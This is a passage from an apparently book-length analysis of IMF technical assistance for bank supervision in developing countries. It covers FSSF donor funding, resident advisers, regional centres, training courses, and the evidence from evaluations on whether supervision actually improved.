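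The overlap probably matters more for the options that nobody raises. A steering committee of donors and the IMF has little reason to ask whether a country with six simple banks should ignore a standard, or adopt half of it. The country's own officials are the most likely to ask, and they are not on the committee. They can raise the question with IMF staff when they agree the work plan, but by then the technical assistance fund has already settled what kinds of help it offers.

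### How far donors choose the topics

The FSSF accounts for a small part of donor-funded work at the IMF. Donors paid for $42 million of the IMF's technical assistance and training in fiscal year 2007, $95 million in 2012 and $176 million in 2019. Their share of the IMF's direct spending on this work rose from less than 30 percent in 2008 to 55 percent in 2019. The growth began because the IMF's income from lending had fallen, so it cut its own budget and asked donors to pay for more.

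The five largest donors gave 60 percent of this money in 2021, down from 71 percent in 2012. Under its rules, the IMF should accept money only where the donor's interests match the IMF's priorities, and should use its own funds to fill any gaps donors leave. Stedman concluded that the system had worked well overall, but found several cases in which the gaps were not filled.

The Middle East and Central Asia received less help between 2016 and 2020 than IMF staff estimated it should have, given the size and level of development of its countries. They put its share at 22 percent, but it received 11 percent of the donor-funded work and 19 percent of the work the IMF paid for itself, so the IMF's own money did not make up the difference. Donors may not be entirely to blame, since some IMF staff said it was hard to engage officials in the region or get governments to commit to longer programmes.

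Some topics also lack funding. Customs reform, for example, attracts very little outside money. IMF staff worried that donors' growing interest in subjects such as gender and climate would leave less for basic institutions. In planning its work for fiscal year 2022, the IMF left out about $24 million of assistance it had already accepted as worthwhile, even though it had $71 million of unused room in its overall budget for such work. In some cases staff were unsure whether the authorities would go ahead. In others, including some work on monetary policy and financial stability, they could not move the money or did not have the right people available.

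Donors' preferences can also affect what countries ask for. The IMF's evaluators found that officials in small states sometimes requested help in areas where they knew there was money, rather than where their needs were most urgent. This weakens the usual defence of donor funding, which is that assistance responds to demand. A voluntary request does not prove that the country would have chosen that reform if it could have spent the money on something else.

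In 2020, during the pandemic, the IMF asked donors for $100 million that its staff could direct to wherever the need was greatest, without asking donors to endorse each project. By December 2021 donors had promised $39.9 million. IMF staff mostly blamed the timing for the shortfall, because many aid agencies had no spare money during the crisis. But some donors who declined told the evaluators that the agenda was unclear and that they would have had less control. One government that contributed said the IMF should not have this much freedom in normal times.

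So the IMF could probably have had more freedom or more money, but not both. Donors' reluctance is understandable, because they have to explain to their taxpayers what the money achieved, and a large pool makes it hard to tell whose contribution paid for what. Some asked the IMF to display their country's name at training sessions. SECO also had a more direct interest. It complained that its evaluators had not considered whether using Swiss experts in Vietnam had brought "potential returns for Switzerland".

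Letting the IMF's Executive Board decide who gets help might be fairer, because the Board represents all the Fund's member countries. Several directors complained that donors were weakening the Board's control. But the European Union and some development ministries did not consider themselves directly represented on the Board, and they worried that it might have too much influence over money they had provided.

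### Other ways to pay

The IMF could pay for all the work itself. In Stedman's account, many of the directors who discussed this wanted the IMF to pay a larger share, though most did not want to turn donors away. The obstacle was money: when the Board agreed to a temporary budget increase in 2021, only about $17 million of it, spread over three years, went to technical assistance and training. Donors had provided ten times as much in 2019 alone.

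Charging the recipients would deal with the problem more directly, because a country that pays can choose what help it gets. The IMF came close to introducing charges. After long discussions, a majority of its Board supported a scale under which richer countries would pay more. Countries with an IMF lending programme would have been exempt, as would any work that donors paid for. Supporters said that charges would show which help countries really wanted, and that governments would take more interest in advice they had bought.

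Opponents replied that the benefits spread to other countries, so the recipient should not pay for them alone. They also feared that countries with urgent needs would go without help. Some saw a conflict of interest in the IMF recommending a reform that only its own experts could help with and then charging for that help. The charges were due to start in May 2009, but the IMF suspended them because of the financial crisis and abandoned them in 2011, except for high-income countries.

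The opponents were probably right about the FSSF's recipients. A central bank that can't afford enough examiners will not spend $1 million on an adviser, however much it wants one. But the supporters were right that a government loses little by accepting free help, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it wants the reform. Many of the regional centres compromise by asking recipients for a small contribution, although some members have not paid what they promised.

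### Aid cuts and the FSSF's second phase

Donor governments reduced their aid budgets in 2025 and 2026, but the IMF's externally financed spending has not fallen yet. The IMF's *FY2026 Budget Outturn* (2026) puts this spending, most of it for technical assistance and training, at $242 million in the year to April 2026, up from an inflation-adjusted $231 million the year before. The $242 million was 84 percent of the amount budgeted.

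These figures are little help in judging the effect of the cuts, because the IMF spends donors' money long after requesting it. In the FSSF's first phase, 84 percent of the contributions had arrived by April 2020, but more than half of the spending came after April 2022. If donors gave less in 2025, recipients might not notice until 2027 or later.

New commitments are a better early sign but less encouraging. The IMF wants up to $40 million for the FSSF's second phase, which began in May 2024 and is due to run until 2029. A year into the phase, it had secured $20.7 million, including $1.7 million from Saudi Arabia that it was still processing. South Korea had joined with $2 million. Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Investment Bank, which together gave 41 percent of the first phase's money, had committed nothing.

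Data for Decisions, an IMF fund that helps countries improve their economic statistics, has a similar shortfall. In June 2026 it had commitments of $25.7 million towards a budget of $45 million, according to Saidi (2026), in *D4D Fund*. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom were not among its donors either.

Aid cuts may have caused some of this, but funds often start a new phase before they have raised all the money, and the IMF was still talking to the FSSF's missing donors in 2025. The donors that had already signed were a different mix from before, and China, Saudi Arabia and South Korea may matter more if the Europeans do not return. All three are on the Basel Committee, so a change of donors would not by itself give countries outside the Committee more influence over the technical assistance.

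A fund can keep running for some time with half its money, but planning becomes harder. In April 2025 the IMF expected its cash and signed agreements to cover the FSSF's planned work until April 2027. That left enough time for short training visits, but a resident adviser who began a two-year stay after the spring of 2025 would still have been in place when the money ran out. Without new money, the IMF would have had trouble promising such an adviser to any central bank.

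## Delivering the help through advisers, regional centres and training

Donors have to commit money for a resident adviser well in advance, because the adviser moves to the country for a year or more. Other kinds of help need less commitment. The IMF can send experts on short visits, base an adviser at a regional centre shared by neighbouring countries, or teach officials on courses, which cost very little per person. Officials can learn on a course how to trace a bank's loans to its owners, and a visiting lawyer can draft the rule that limits those loans, but a new examiner may need an adviser working alongside them while they read the loan files.

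### Short missions

In the first phase of the FSSF, the IMF sent 101 follow-up missions to the countries it had reviewed, on top of the work of its resident advisers. Six of the 15 countries and territories with follow-up projects had no resident adviser, so they relied mainly on these visits.

One of the six was the West Bank and Gaza. The Palestine Monetary Authority, which supervises the banks there, had parts of a plan for a banking crisis scattered across different policies. It also lacked some basic powers, such as the power to set up a bridge bank, which keeps a failed bank's services running until the authorities find a buyer.

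The IMF's first follow-up mission reviewed the legal rules for failing banks. The second looked at how the authority could separate closing banks from supervising them. IMF lawyers and bank specialists then commented from headquarters on draft amendments to the banking law. Later missions improved the crisis plan and helped write a manual. By the end, the authority had completed its new rules, assigned staff to the work and prepared plans for the possible failure of its most important domestic banks.

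The IMF also reviewed the authority's stress test, which measured how banks would cope with one shock at a time, and advised it to test several at once. The authority did so and found that several banks would fall below the minimum capital requirement. It soon discussed ways to raise their capital. The whole project cost about $0.4 million.

These tasks suited short visits, because each led to a document or a calculation that the authority's own staff could finish. The original project also covered ordinary bank supervision, but the IMF dropped that part in 2022, when the pandemic and the conflict forced it to narrow the work. It has since left supervision to its regional centre for the Middle East.

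Short missions are also an expensive way to buy an expert's time. IMF staff found in the *Review of the Fund's Regional Technical Assistance Centers* (2005) that a day's work on site generally cost more on a short mission than from an adviser at a regional centre, which in turn cost more than a day of other long-term help. Short missions presumably cost more because flights and preparation are spread over fewer days. But the staff warned that the results may not be comparable, and a visiting specialist may have skills that no adviser in the region has.

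### Resident advisers and their cost

The FSSF paid for nine resident advisers in its first phase, five on bank supervision and four on risks to the financial system as a whole. In Djibouti, the central bank resumed on-site inspections of banks under its adviser's guidance. In the Gambia, the adviser helped the central bank create a reporting template and a dashboard for its quarterly analysis, which gave it a better view of large borrowers, as a supervisor needs in order to check whether any of them also own the bank.

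A visiting expert could probably have designed the Gambian template, but a resident adviser is still there when the first quarterly figures arrive and can help staff deal with the mistakes in them.

The table shows what the IMF spent from the fund on each country's follow-up project up to the end of the first phase.

| Country or territory | Resident adviser's subject | Cost ($ million) | Project continued into Phase II |
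|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Bank supervision | 1.31 | Yes |
| The Gambia | Bank supervision | 1.30 | No |
| Cambodia | System-wide risk | 1.28 | No |
| Sri Lanka | System-wide risk | 1.21 | No |
| Uganda | Bank supervision | 0.99 | No |
| Rwanda | Bank supervision | 0.89 | Yes |
| Uzbekistan | System-wide risk | 0.80 | No |
| Djibouti | Bank supervision | 0.74 | No |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | System-wide risk | 0.71 | Yes |
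| Zimbabwe | No adviser | 0.62 | No |
| Kosovo | No adviser | 0.49 | No |
| Guinea | No adviser | 0.41 | No |
| West Bank and Gaza | No adviser | 0.40 | No |
| Cabo Verde | No adviser | 0.20 | Yes |
| Lesotho | No adviser | 0.09 | Yes |

The nine projects with an adviser cost $1.02 million on average, compared with $0.37 million for the six without one. The cheapest project with an adviser cost more than the most expensive project without one.

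The accounts give only a total for each country, so the difference of about $0.65 million can't be taken as the cost of an adviser. Projects with an adviser also paid for short missions, and may have been larger in other ways. In Uzbekistan, $0.8 million covered an adviser for almost two years as well as the missions on stress testing and emergency lending, so the adviser must have cost less than about $0.4 million a year.

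Sri Lanka's project cost 50 percent more than Uzbekistan's, although its adviser's posting was much more disrupted. The pandemic forced the adviser to work remotely for several months before moving to Sri Lanka. The economic crisis of 2022 then made the country less safe, and the IMF ended the contract early, in February 2023.

Five of the projects were also unfinished. Excluding them, projects with an adviser averaged $1.05 million and those without one averaged $0.48 million, which narrows the gap to $0.57 million. The accounts may also leave out help that other funds paid for. In Cabo Verde, one of the IMF's regional centres gave advice on bank supervision that followed the FSSF's plan, so the country probably received help worth more than $0.2 million.

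An adviser's effect is even harder to isolate than the price. The IMF believes that an adviser's continuous presence can make assistance much more effective, partly because the adviser can explain to senior managers how many staff the new work will need. This is plausible, but the IMF did not assign advisers to countries at random, and it may have preferred agencies that were keen to reform or had more to do. Kosovo had no resident adviser under the fund but still revised its banking law and moved towards more risk-based supervision of insurers.

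The fund's independent evaluators asked the IMF to set criteria for using resident advisers cost-effectively and to plan the mix of advisers and short missions more carefully. The IMF agreed to be more systematic, but warned that cost figures would not capture the less tangible benefits of long-term support for an agency that cannot absorb much help at once. The IMF may well be right, but donors will find these benefits hard to check.

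An adviser inside a central bank is also useful to the IMF. The IMF credits the fund's advisers with helping it fit its economic reviews and loan programmes to what local staff could manage. A central bank benefits if this leads to more realistic deadlines, but its officials may be less frank with an adviser whose employer also sets the conditions of the country's loan.

The work is rarely finished when an adviser leaves. Djibouti's adviser left in September 2024, and the IMF thought the central bank still badly needed to improve its inspections. The regional centre for the Middle East was ready to take over.

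### How the regional centres grew

The IMF opened its first regional assistance centre in 1993 for the Pacific islands, and one for the Caribbean in 2001, because its usual way of sending experts had proved too expensive in both regions. A small island's central bank may need a supervision expert for only a few weeks a year, and an adviser based nearby can split the year among several islands. The Pacific centre, in Fiji, now serves 16 countries and territories, and the Caribbean centre, in Barbados, serves 23.

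The IMF opened its next centres for East Africa in 2002 and West Africa in 2003, after African leaders asked for more help in building up their institutions. It added one for the Middle East in 2004, partly to help countries rebuild basic economic institutions after conflict.

There are now 17 regional centres, according to the IMF's *Regional Capacity Development Centers*. Five are mainly training institutes, and the one in Vienna, founded in 1992, is older than the Pacific centre. The number of other centres has grown from five in 2005 to 12.

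A centre houses several advisers, each with a speciality such as tax collection, government budgets, statistics or bank supervision. In fiscal year 2004 four centres cost $12.5 million, or about $3.1 million each. For every dollar they spent on advisers, visiting experts and training, the IMF spent another 39 cents on management and support. IMF staff expected this to fall to about 33 cents as the newer centres became busier.

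In the budget for fiscal year 2006, donors covered about 77 percent of the regional centres' field costs, mainly for advisers, short-term experts and training. The IMF paid 18 percent, which covered each centre's coordinator and most of the office costs. Host countries contributed the remaining 5 percent in kind, such as offices and local staff. Donors and host countries still provide more than 75 percent of the resources, so the proportions seem to have changed little.

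In some regions the centres clearly increased the amount of help. Caribbean countries received 3.8 person-years of IMF assistance in fiscal year 2001, before their centre opened, and 13.1 in 2005. In East Africa, the total rose only from 17.2 person-years in 2002 to 17.6 in 2005, because IMF headquarters halved its own help as the centre expanded. This comparison somewhat understates the increase, since 2002 was an unusually busy year and the average for the five years before the centre opened was 12.3. Still, the centre replaced a good deal of help that East African countries had already been getting.

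The East African countries may still have gained from the change. In a survey for the 2005 review, IMF staff valued the centres' advisers for providing continuity and following up on problems that missions from Washington had found. Officials could also reach the advisers more easily between visits.

### Who decides what a centre does

Each centre has a steering committee made up of the countries it serves, donors and the IMF. The committee discusses priorities and endorses the centre's work plan. This gives recipients a formal role that they lack on the FSSF's committee.

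Recipients had real influence in the early centres. The IMF sent the Caribbean committee a ranked list of candidates for resident adviser posts, and according to the 2005 review, a committee might choose a lower-ranked one. Work plans sometimes included subjects outside the main expertise of the IMF's specialist departments because national authorities wanted them. The departments complained that they had to answer for the quality of work they had not chosen. Nobody had clearly settled whether the committees, the centres or the departments had the final word.

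The IMF's staff proposed making the specialist departments responsible for technical supervision and for choosing the short-term experts, although a department could leave that choice to the centre. The staff accepted that recipients and donors might not like this. An unqualified expert can do serious damage to a small supervisory agency, which is a good reason to let the departments choose. But if the IMF chooses all the experts, recipients have less control over the advice they get.

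A country also gains less from a seat on the committee if it cannot use it well. CCAMTAC, the centre in Almaty, Kazakhstan, serves nine countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia, including Mongolia. Some of them sent delegates who lacked the seniority or technical knowledge to discuss priorities properly, according to the IMF's *External Mid-Term Evaluation of CCAMTAC* (2025), conducted by the consultancy BDO. An agency with few experts will struggle to spare one for a meeting abroad.

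The IMF had also hoped that countries would use the meetings to question each other about what they had done with the help. By 2005 they had hardly done so at the Pacific, Caribbean or African centres. Officials did compare experiences at workshops, where discussion was less formal.

### A supervision adviser's year

A supervision adviser at a regional centre starts with requests from several countries. At the Almaty centre, most come from the authorities themselves, since only Armenia and Tajikistan had reform programmes agreed with the IMF when BDO did its evaluation. The adviser has to fit the requests into the work plan, agree the details with IMF headquarters and the country, and decide which jobs to give to visiting experts. The adviser also has to spend time on paperwork. In the centre's early days, approval for a briefing paper could take up to two months, although most IMF staff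 now seem satisfied with the planning process.

The countries may need very different help. Mongolia's central bank had only just begun to adopt risk-based supervision, in which examiners spend most of their time on the banks and activities most likely to cause trouble. Georgia had a more developed system and wanted help with narrower subjects, such as the risk that the other party to a financial contract will not pay. In Armenia, the centre began by working on policies and procedures, then held a workshop for the main staff involved, and then arranged a secondment to Georgia so that Armenian staff could see how supervision worked there.

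Advisers also have to adjust to other donors' projects. In Mongolia, the centre's staff discovered a World Bank project on a related part of bank supervision and had to work around it at short notice. This may be a common problem, since 46 percent of the IMF staff who answered BDO's survey did not know whether their projects complemented other donors' work. Some of them visited the region only briefly, but the planning was supposed to include avoiding duplicate work.

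The IMF's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo gives some idea of what a shared adviser can achieve. The adviser, from the regional centre in Gabon, worked on supervision as well as the banking rules. In fiscal year 2024 the central bank improved its method for checking loan files during inspections. The following year it revised its whole inspection manual and began using a new system for scoring banks. The IMF also trained junior supervisors to review loan files.

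Most countries should probably expect less than this from a regional adviser. In fiscal year 2024 the Congo received more assistance than any other country from the IMF department that handles banking, and its central bank was keen to use it. Other countries served by the same centre also needed the adviser's time.

### An evaluation of the Almaty centre

BDO's evaluation covered the Almaty centre from its opening in February 2021 to September 2024. The consultants examined 24 of its 124 projects in detail and scored each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on five criteria. They also interviewed officials, advisers and donors, and wrote case studies of Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Uzbekistan. In addition, 44 recipient officials and 83 IMF staff answered surveys, a response rate of 44 percent for each group.

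The table gives average scores for all the projects and for those of the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, which include work on bank supervision and central bank operations.

| Criterion | What BDO judged | All projects | Monetary and capital markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the help met the country's needs | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Coherence | Whether it fitted with other reforms and assistance | 3.3 | 3.6 |
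| Effectiveness | Whether it was achieving its aims | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Efficiency | Whether it was timely and good value | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Sustainability | Whether the benefits were likely to last | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Overall | Average of the five criteria | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The monetary and capital markets projects did best overall. One reason may be that they dealt largely with central banks, which in this region tend to be more capable than other agencies and lose fewer staff, perhaps because they pay better. Tax collection projects did worse, and several revenue agencies lost interest after the first visit.

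These are good scores, but they depend heavily on the opinions of people who gave or received the help. To judge effectiveness, the consultants started with the IMF's own ratings of its projects and checked them against documents, interviews and surveys. The financial records were too incomplete to link spending with results, so the efficiency score also depends partly on what people told the consultants. The four case studies covered countries where the centre had spent a lot, and it may have spent more there because the authorities were cooperative.

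BDO did not assess the centre's impact because the IMF thought it was too early. One recipient agency complained that it was hard to tell how much its staff had learned, because nobody had assessed their skills before and after the help. BDO recommended that the centre start making these assessments.

The most impressive figures come from central banking rather than supervision. The centre advised Uzbekistan on developing a market in which banks borrow from each other for short periods against securities. After this advice, turnover rose from the equivalent of $48.5 million in 2022 to $21.7 billion in 2024, according to the IMF. Uzbekistan was already reforming its financial sector, so the increase can't all be credited to the centre.

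The evidence on supervision was more mixed. The centre helped Georgia introduce a new international accounting standard for banks' losses on loans. BDO judged the work effective, but data from before and after the change could not be compared because nobody had prepared tables to link them. BDO thought the centre could have foreseen this problem. In Mongolia, the central bank said the assistance had already led to major banking reforms, while IMF advisers saw the way decisions were made there as a long-term difficulty. Both may be right, because a central bank can pass new rules quickly and still take a long time to decide what to do about a particular bank.

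### Courses for supervisors

Courses reach far more people than advisers do. In fiscal year 2005 the five regional centres held 62 seminars and workshops for 1,695 participants, who attended for about a week on average. According to the IMF, training accounted for only about 15 percent of the centres' spending on delivering assistance. Subjects ranged from calculating price indices to dealing with banks' bad loans, so only some of the participants were supervisors.

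The IMF runs a more specialised online course for supervisors jointly with the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Participants study for about 70 hours between September and March, using IMF case material, seven live webinars and tutorials from FSI Connect. FSI Connect is the institute's e-learning service and is open only to central banks, supervisors, deposit insurers and similar public bodies.

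The course teaches the basic ideas of bank regulation and supervision, with examples of how authorities in countries such as Peru, Nigeria, Malaysia and Switzerland have applied them. It serves as an introduction for new supervisors and a refresher for experienced ones. About 3,000 people from 130 countries took part in its first seven editions, and nearly a third came from countries eligible for the FSSF. The IMF puts the completion rate at around 58 percent, and about 95 percent of participants rated the course satisfactory or very satisfactory.

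In its first phase, the FSSF spent only $74,000 on FSI Connect training, less than a tenth of the average cost of a project with a resident adviser. That figure probably excludes much of the cost of writing the tutorials and paying the staff who taught the webinars. Even so, putting another hundred supervisors through an existing online course costs very little, while providing a resident adviser to another central bank means paying for another adviser.

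A 58 percent completion rate seems reasonable for busy officials. The IMF's separate online course on supervising cyber risk, which is also open to the public, lost many more of its participants. Of the 5,565 people who registered, 2,460 took an active part and 1,557 passed. Fewer than half of those who registered were government officials, so the low pass rate may be a poor guide to how supervisors did.

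Courses can also make a later visit more useful. In one country that had suffered a cyber incident, 184 people enrolled in the cyber course before IMF experts arrived, and 83 completed it. The experts could then spend less time on basic explanations and more on the country's own systems.

Training organisations also work within countries, as the Toronto Centre did with its mission on gender equality in the Congo. An outside trainer can therefore introduce subjects well beyond the banking rules a country first agreed to adopt.

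None of these figures measures whether the participants became better supervisors. Someone can enjoy a course without learning much from it, and an agency may not let its staff use what they learned. BDO found that the centre in Almaty had measured what participants learned in only a few cases, such as a longer programme for one group of officials. The feedback forms mostly covered whether participants were satisfied, thought the knowledge would be useful and would recommend the event.

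### Whether training also persuades

Supervisors on the IMF's online course learn about the Basel Committee's standards from the BIS, which also hosts the Committee's secretariat. The case studies show how authorities have applied the standards. A supervisor who spends 70 hours on the course will probably become more confident about applying them, and may also come to believe that their country should adopt them. Training could then create some of the demand that donors later cite as evidence that a country wanted help.

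Officials from other countries may be more persuasive than experts. One country was reluctant to join the Almaty centre because its authorities doubted they would benefit. According to the IMF, they changed their minds after attending workshops and finding that their neighbours had similar priorities. Authorities in another country accepted that they needed the centre's tools after hearing from countries that had used them. Uzbekistan's central bank particularly valued advice from Georgia, which had made the same reforms about ten years earlier.

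BDO wanted the centre to use more experts from the region. It argued that officials may dismiss a reform proposed by experts from rich countries but take it seriously once a neighbouring country has made it work. Regional experts also cost less because they travel shorter distances.

Adoption is just as voluntary after persuasion of this kind. An official who has watched Georgian supervisors at work can decide on better grounds than one who has only read an assessor's recommendation. But the organisers choose whom to invite, and they have little reason to invite a country that regretted adopting a rule, even though officials need to hear about some failures to judge a standard fairly.

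Training also makes it easier to argue for a different rule. A supervisor who doesn't understand Basel III's liquidity requirements can copy or ignore them, but can't easily explain why a simpler rule would be enough for a country with a few small banks. The central bank of the Congo moved its rules closer to Basel III and adopted simplified approaches where necessary. In the West Bank and Gaza, the IMF helped design rules for dealing with failing banks. These rules followed international standards but were in proportion to the local banking system.

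The advisers supported the changes in both cases, so these examples do not show that officials would have prevailed if the advisers had objected. Some governments in the Almaty centre's region went against its advice by publishing only part of their financial statistics or none at all, so accepting help did not oblige them to follow its advice. However, BDO suspected that some authorities simply wanted to hide unfavourable figures.

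The same course can persuade one official that a standard is right and give another the knowledge to challenge it. To find out which happens more often, someone would have to ask officials what they thought of the standard before and after their training. The tests that BDO recommended would measure only officials' skills, but adding a few questions about their views of the standard would cost very little.

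## Checking whether the help changed supervision

Safer banks are several steps away from a course or an adviser's visit, and the help can fail at any of them.

### From a mission to a safer bank

Suppose an expert helps a central bank limit what banks lend to their owners. The table lists the steps that lead to a safer bank and the evidence that would show each one happened.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
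|---|---|---|
| Mission held | The expert visits the central bank | A mission report |
| Rule drafted | The expert and local lawyers write a limit on the loans | The draft |
| Rule adopted | Parliament or the central bank puts the limit into force | The official gazette |
| Rule applied to a bank | Examiners find a bank over the limit and make it cut the loans | Inspection files, orders and fines |
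| Bank made safer | The bank could survive the failure of its owner's company | Several years of data on its loans and capital, and a comparison with similar banks |

When the IMF's evaluators studied assistance to six countries, they similarly distinguished between an agency first having the technical ability to do its job and then using that ability, which political interference may prevent. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Measuring the Effectiveness of TA*, early results are easy to count but reveal little about the final effect, while later results depend heavily on things the IMF does not control.

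Better supervision can also make the figures look worse. If examiners learn to spot bad loans they used to miss, recorded bad loans will rise. Reported lending to banks' owners will probably rise too, once examiners start tracing hidden shareholdings. An evaluator would have to work out whether banks had more of these loans or examiners were just finding more of them, perhaps by applying the new method to old loan files.

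In Cambodia the evaluators could follow the steps almost to the end. The IMF provided 1,679 person-days of help with banking between fiscal years 1999 and 2003. The central bank made banks apply for new licences, which cut the number of banks from 31 to 17, and stronger rules forced banks to raise more capital. Deposits grew by 22 percent in 2002, which the evaluators took as a sign of greater confidence, though deposits can grow for other reasons. The evaluators gave much of the credit to the head of the central bank, who had argued for the reform at the highest levels. They also found that the central bank's staff, despite their growing skills, had become reluctant to try anything new without the IMF's guidance.

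### Where the FSSF's reported results stop

Activity is the easiest thing for a provider to report. The IMF delivered 31 activities under the FSSF in fiscal year 2025, or 94 percent of those it had planned, but these figures don't show what the supervisors did afterwards.

The fund's results table for its first phase set more ambitious targets. The IMF wanted countries to adopt new banking regulations and enforce them effectively. It also wanted insurance supervisors to rate most insurers and use the ratings to decide which companies to inspect and whether to let them pay dividends. Evidence that these targets were met would have shown that supervisors were applying rules to particular firms.

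However, the IMF mostly used these headings to list countries where it said supervision had improved. It did not report how many banks had broken a rule or what supervisors had done about it. In several cases, the IMF also described more progress in the table than elsewhere in the same report.

| Country | Result in the table | Fuller account in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | Deposit insurance legislation adopted and implemented | The central bank's board approved a bill |
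| The Gambia | Risk-based supervision implemented | The central bank carried out a pilot examination |
| Kosovo | Risk-based supervision implemented | The authorities moved closer to it for insurers |
| Uganda | Risk-based supervision implemented | The IMF was still offering to help finish the work |
| Zimbabwe | Framework for failing banks established | Lawyers added the powers to a draft banking act |

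Staff who have to summarize a project in a few words may use "implemented" loosely, and some of these countries may have made more progress since. But a donor who read only the table would think the Gambia had a working deposit insurance law, when the text describes only a bill.

The fund's work on statistics is easier to check because it had numerical targets. The IMF wanted 29 more countries to report basic indicators of their banks' health to its database. It counted 27 that had started to compile the figures, but only 11 reported regularly. One more had sent provisional figures, and the other 15 were compiling them for internal use. The IMF set no comparable targets for supervision, such as the number of inspections or the share of violations that banks had corrected.

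Uganda's project gave the central bank a stress-testing tool that let it match the five largest banks' capital levels more accurately to their risks. To show that these banks became safer, the IMF would need to report how much capital they added and whether the tests led them to add it.

### Mock compliance

Some governments adopt a rule and then avoid applying it. The political scientist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), his study of how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international standards after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Outsiders pressed these governments to accept the standards, but many local banks and companies stood to lose from strict enforcement.

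Walter argued that mock compliance was most likely where a standard imposed high costs on local firms and outsiders could not easily see whether officials applied it. Standards for publishing economic data worked better, because anyone could check whether the figures had appeared and few firms had a reason to object. Limits on loans to bank owners are a much harder case, because they threaten some of the richest people in a country and most of the evidence is in confidential loan files.

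Help with drafting can make mock compliance easier. An adviser can write a good law at little cost to the government, but enforcing it will be just as unpopular as before. The government can then show the new law to the IMF, and the donor can report it as a result. Without the adviser, the government might have had to admit that it had done nothing.

Paying for drafting can still be worthwhile, because advice that seems wasted may become useful when someone wants to act on it. In Honduras, some of the bank supervisor's senior managers had little commitment to reform, and the agency ignored many of the IMF's main recommendations. IMF staff did not report this candidly at the time. After a new government took office in 2002, new managers set deadlines for banks to comply and drafted laws in line with the IMF's advice, which Congress later approved.

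Honduras still had difficulty enforcing penalties because its courts were weak, and IMF specialists continued to find the banks fragile. A supervisor in this position may want to apply the law but be unable to, which looks much like mock compliance from outside. One way to tell the two apart is to remove the practical obstacles. If an agency has trained examiners, a clear rule and legal protection, and still never acts against a large bank, lack of capacity is no longer a convincing explanation.

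### The evaluation of the FSSF

Outside evaluators reviewed the FSSF's first phase in May 2023. The IMF's summary of their report describes the ratings as very good but does not name the evaluators or give the scores. The evaluators concluded that the fund had performed well and that its work was relevant and fitted in with the IMF's other activities. They also acknowledged that the pandemic had seriously disrupted reform in every recipient country, which probably lowered the scores for effectiveness, efficiency and impact.

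The evaluation came too early to settle whether supervision had changed. The IMF had carried out only 51 of the first phase's 101 follow-up missions by the end of April 2023. The resident adviser in Uzbekistan was still at work, and the follow-up project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was about to begin.

The evaluators made nine recommendations and gave four high priority. Two of the four were the warnings about how much help agencies could use and about committing all the money at the start. They also wanted the IMF to define the purpose of its diagnostic reviews more clearly and to agree with donors on how countries with a review should rank in the statistics work.

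The evaluators gave only medium priority to better monitoring of whether countries carried out the advice. This seems too low, since without such monitoring donors cannot tell whether the other changes work. They also asked for a "theory of change", an explanation of how the fund's activities should lead to its intended results.

The IMF promised to review results twice a year and to rate how far countries had carried out the action plans its missions left. Resident advisers would monitor the work of visiting experts. This should make it harder to count a forgotten draft law as progress, but IMF staff and advisers would still be checking the results of IMF help.

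### The 2022 evaluation of the IMF's assistance

In 2022, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a broader study, *Assessment of IMF Capacity Development, 2012–2020*. The evaluators used project ratings, earlier evaluations, surveys and 19 country case studies, and found the case studies the most useful.

The IMF's own project managers rated the projects, scoring each intended outcome from 1 (not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved). For projects completed by the end of 2020, they rated 55 percent of outcomes as largely or fully achieved. The table shows average ratings for the subjects closest to banking.

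| Subject | Completed projects | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and fiscal law reform | 11 | 3.13 |
| Central bank operations | 11 | 2.91 |
| Financial supervision and regulation | 14 | 2.31 |
| Monetary and macroprudential policy | 8 | 2.12 |
| Systemic risk analysis | 10 | 1.97 |
| Financial crisis management | 9 | 1.50 |
| All subjects, including tax and statistics | 160 | 2.50 |

Supervision projects scored a little above "partially achieved". Law reform projects scored much higher, as one would expect if writing a law is easier than changing how an agency works. But there were few projects, and the law projects may have had easier targets. The last four subjects before the total largely match the FSSF's own, and their 41 projects averaged only about 2.0. Most of the fund's follow-up work came later, so these ratings are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how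 well the fund performed.

Recipients were more positive about the projects than the project managers, even though the managers were rating their own work. Among officials from countries that had received a lot of help, 93 percent agreed that IMF projects achieved their near-term aims, and 90 percent agreed that the help had a lasting effect on institutions. Perhaps officials were judging the help in general, while managers had to score specific targets. Officials who hope for more free assistance also have little reason to criticize it. The evaluators thought their case studies suggested somewhat more success than the managers' ratings did.

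They concluded that the IMF's help had, overall, helped countries build stronger institutions, but the evidence on lasting effects was mixed. Georgia and Sri Lanka both received a great deal of assistance and made progress during their IMF loan programmes. When the programmes ended, Georgia continued the reforms, but Sri Lanka reversed those it had never really supported. The IMF's rating system would have missed this difference because it is not designed to track results after a project ends.

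The evaluators suggested that the IMF examine the long-term effects of its work country by country. They also noted that, unlike the IMF, some other providers make authorities sign a project's terms of reference or commit to supporting the experts. They wanted the IMF to consult recipients more consistently when it sets and rates targets. A central bank could then object if the IMF described an unused manual as a success.

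Outsiders can seldom check the ratings. In the 19 countries, the IMF had published an average of only 5.4 percent of its technical assistance reports. It has since made publication easier, but the evaluation came too early to judge the effect.

### Why the gains disappear

Staff turnover can undo successful training. In Moldova, the evaluators found that much of the capacity the IMF had helped build faded over time, so the IMF had to repeat some of its help. The IMF had not dealt with pay, motivation and other reasons people left public agencies. In Honduras, low salaries and the replacement of staff after elections kept agencies from building experience. Cambodia's central bank paid better, paid on time and offered a clear career path, and very few of its staff left.

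Missing data can stop a project even when the staff remain. Some FSSF recipients lacked the figures needed for stress tests, and others hesitated to share them with the experts. An adviser can still build a model when the supervisor lacks data on large borrowers, but the results will be of little use.

Providers sometimes offer more help than local agencies can use. In Liberia, there were signs that IMF staff had done so because of pressure to deliver the work planned under a special fund. The FSSF's rule of two or three subjects per project should reduce this risk, but it does not limit what the World Bank and other donors offer the same officials.

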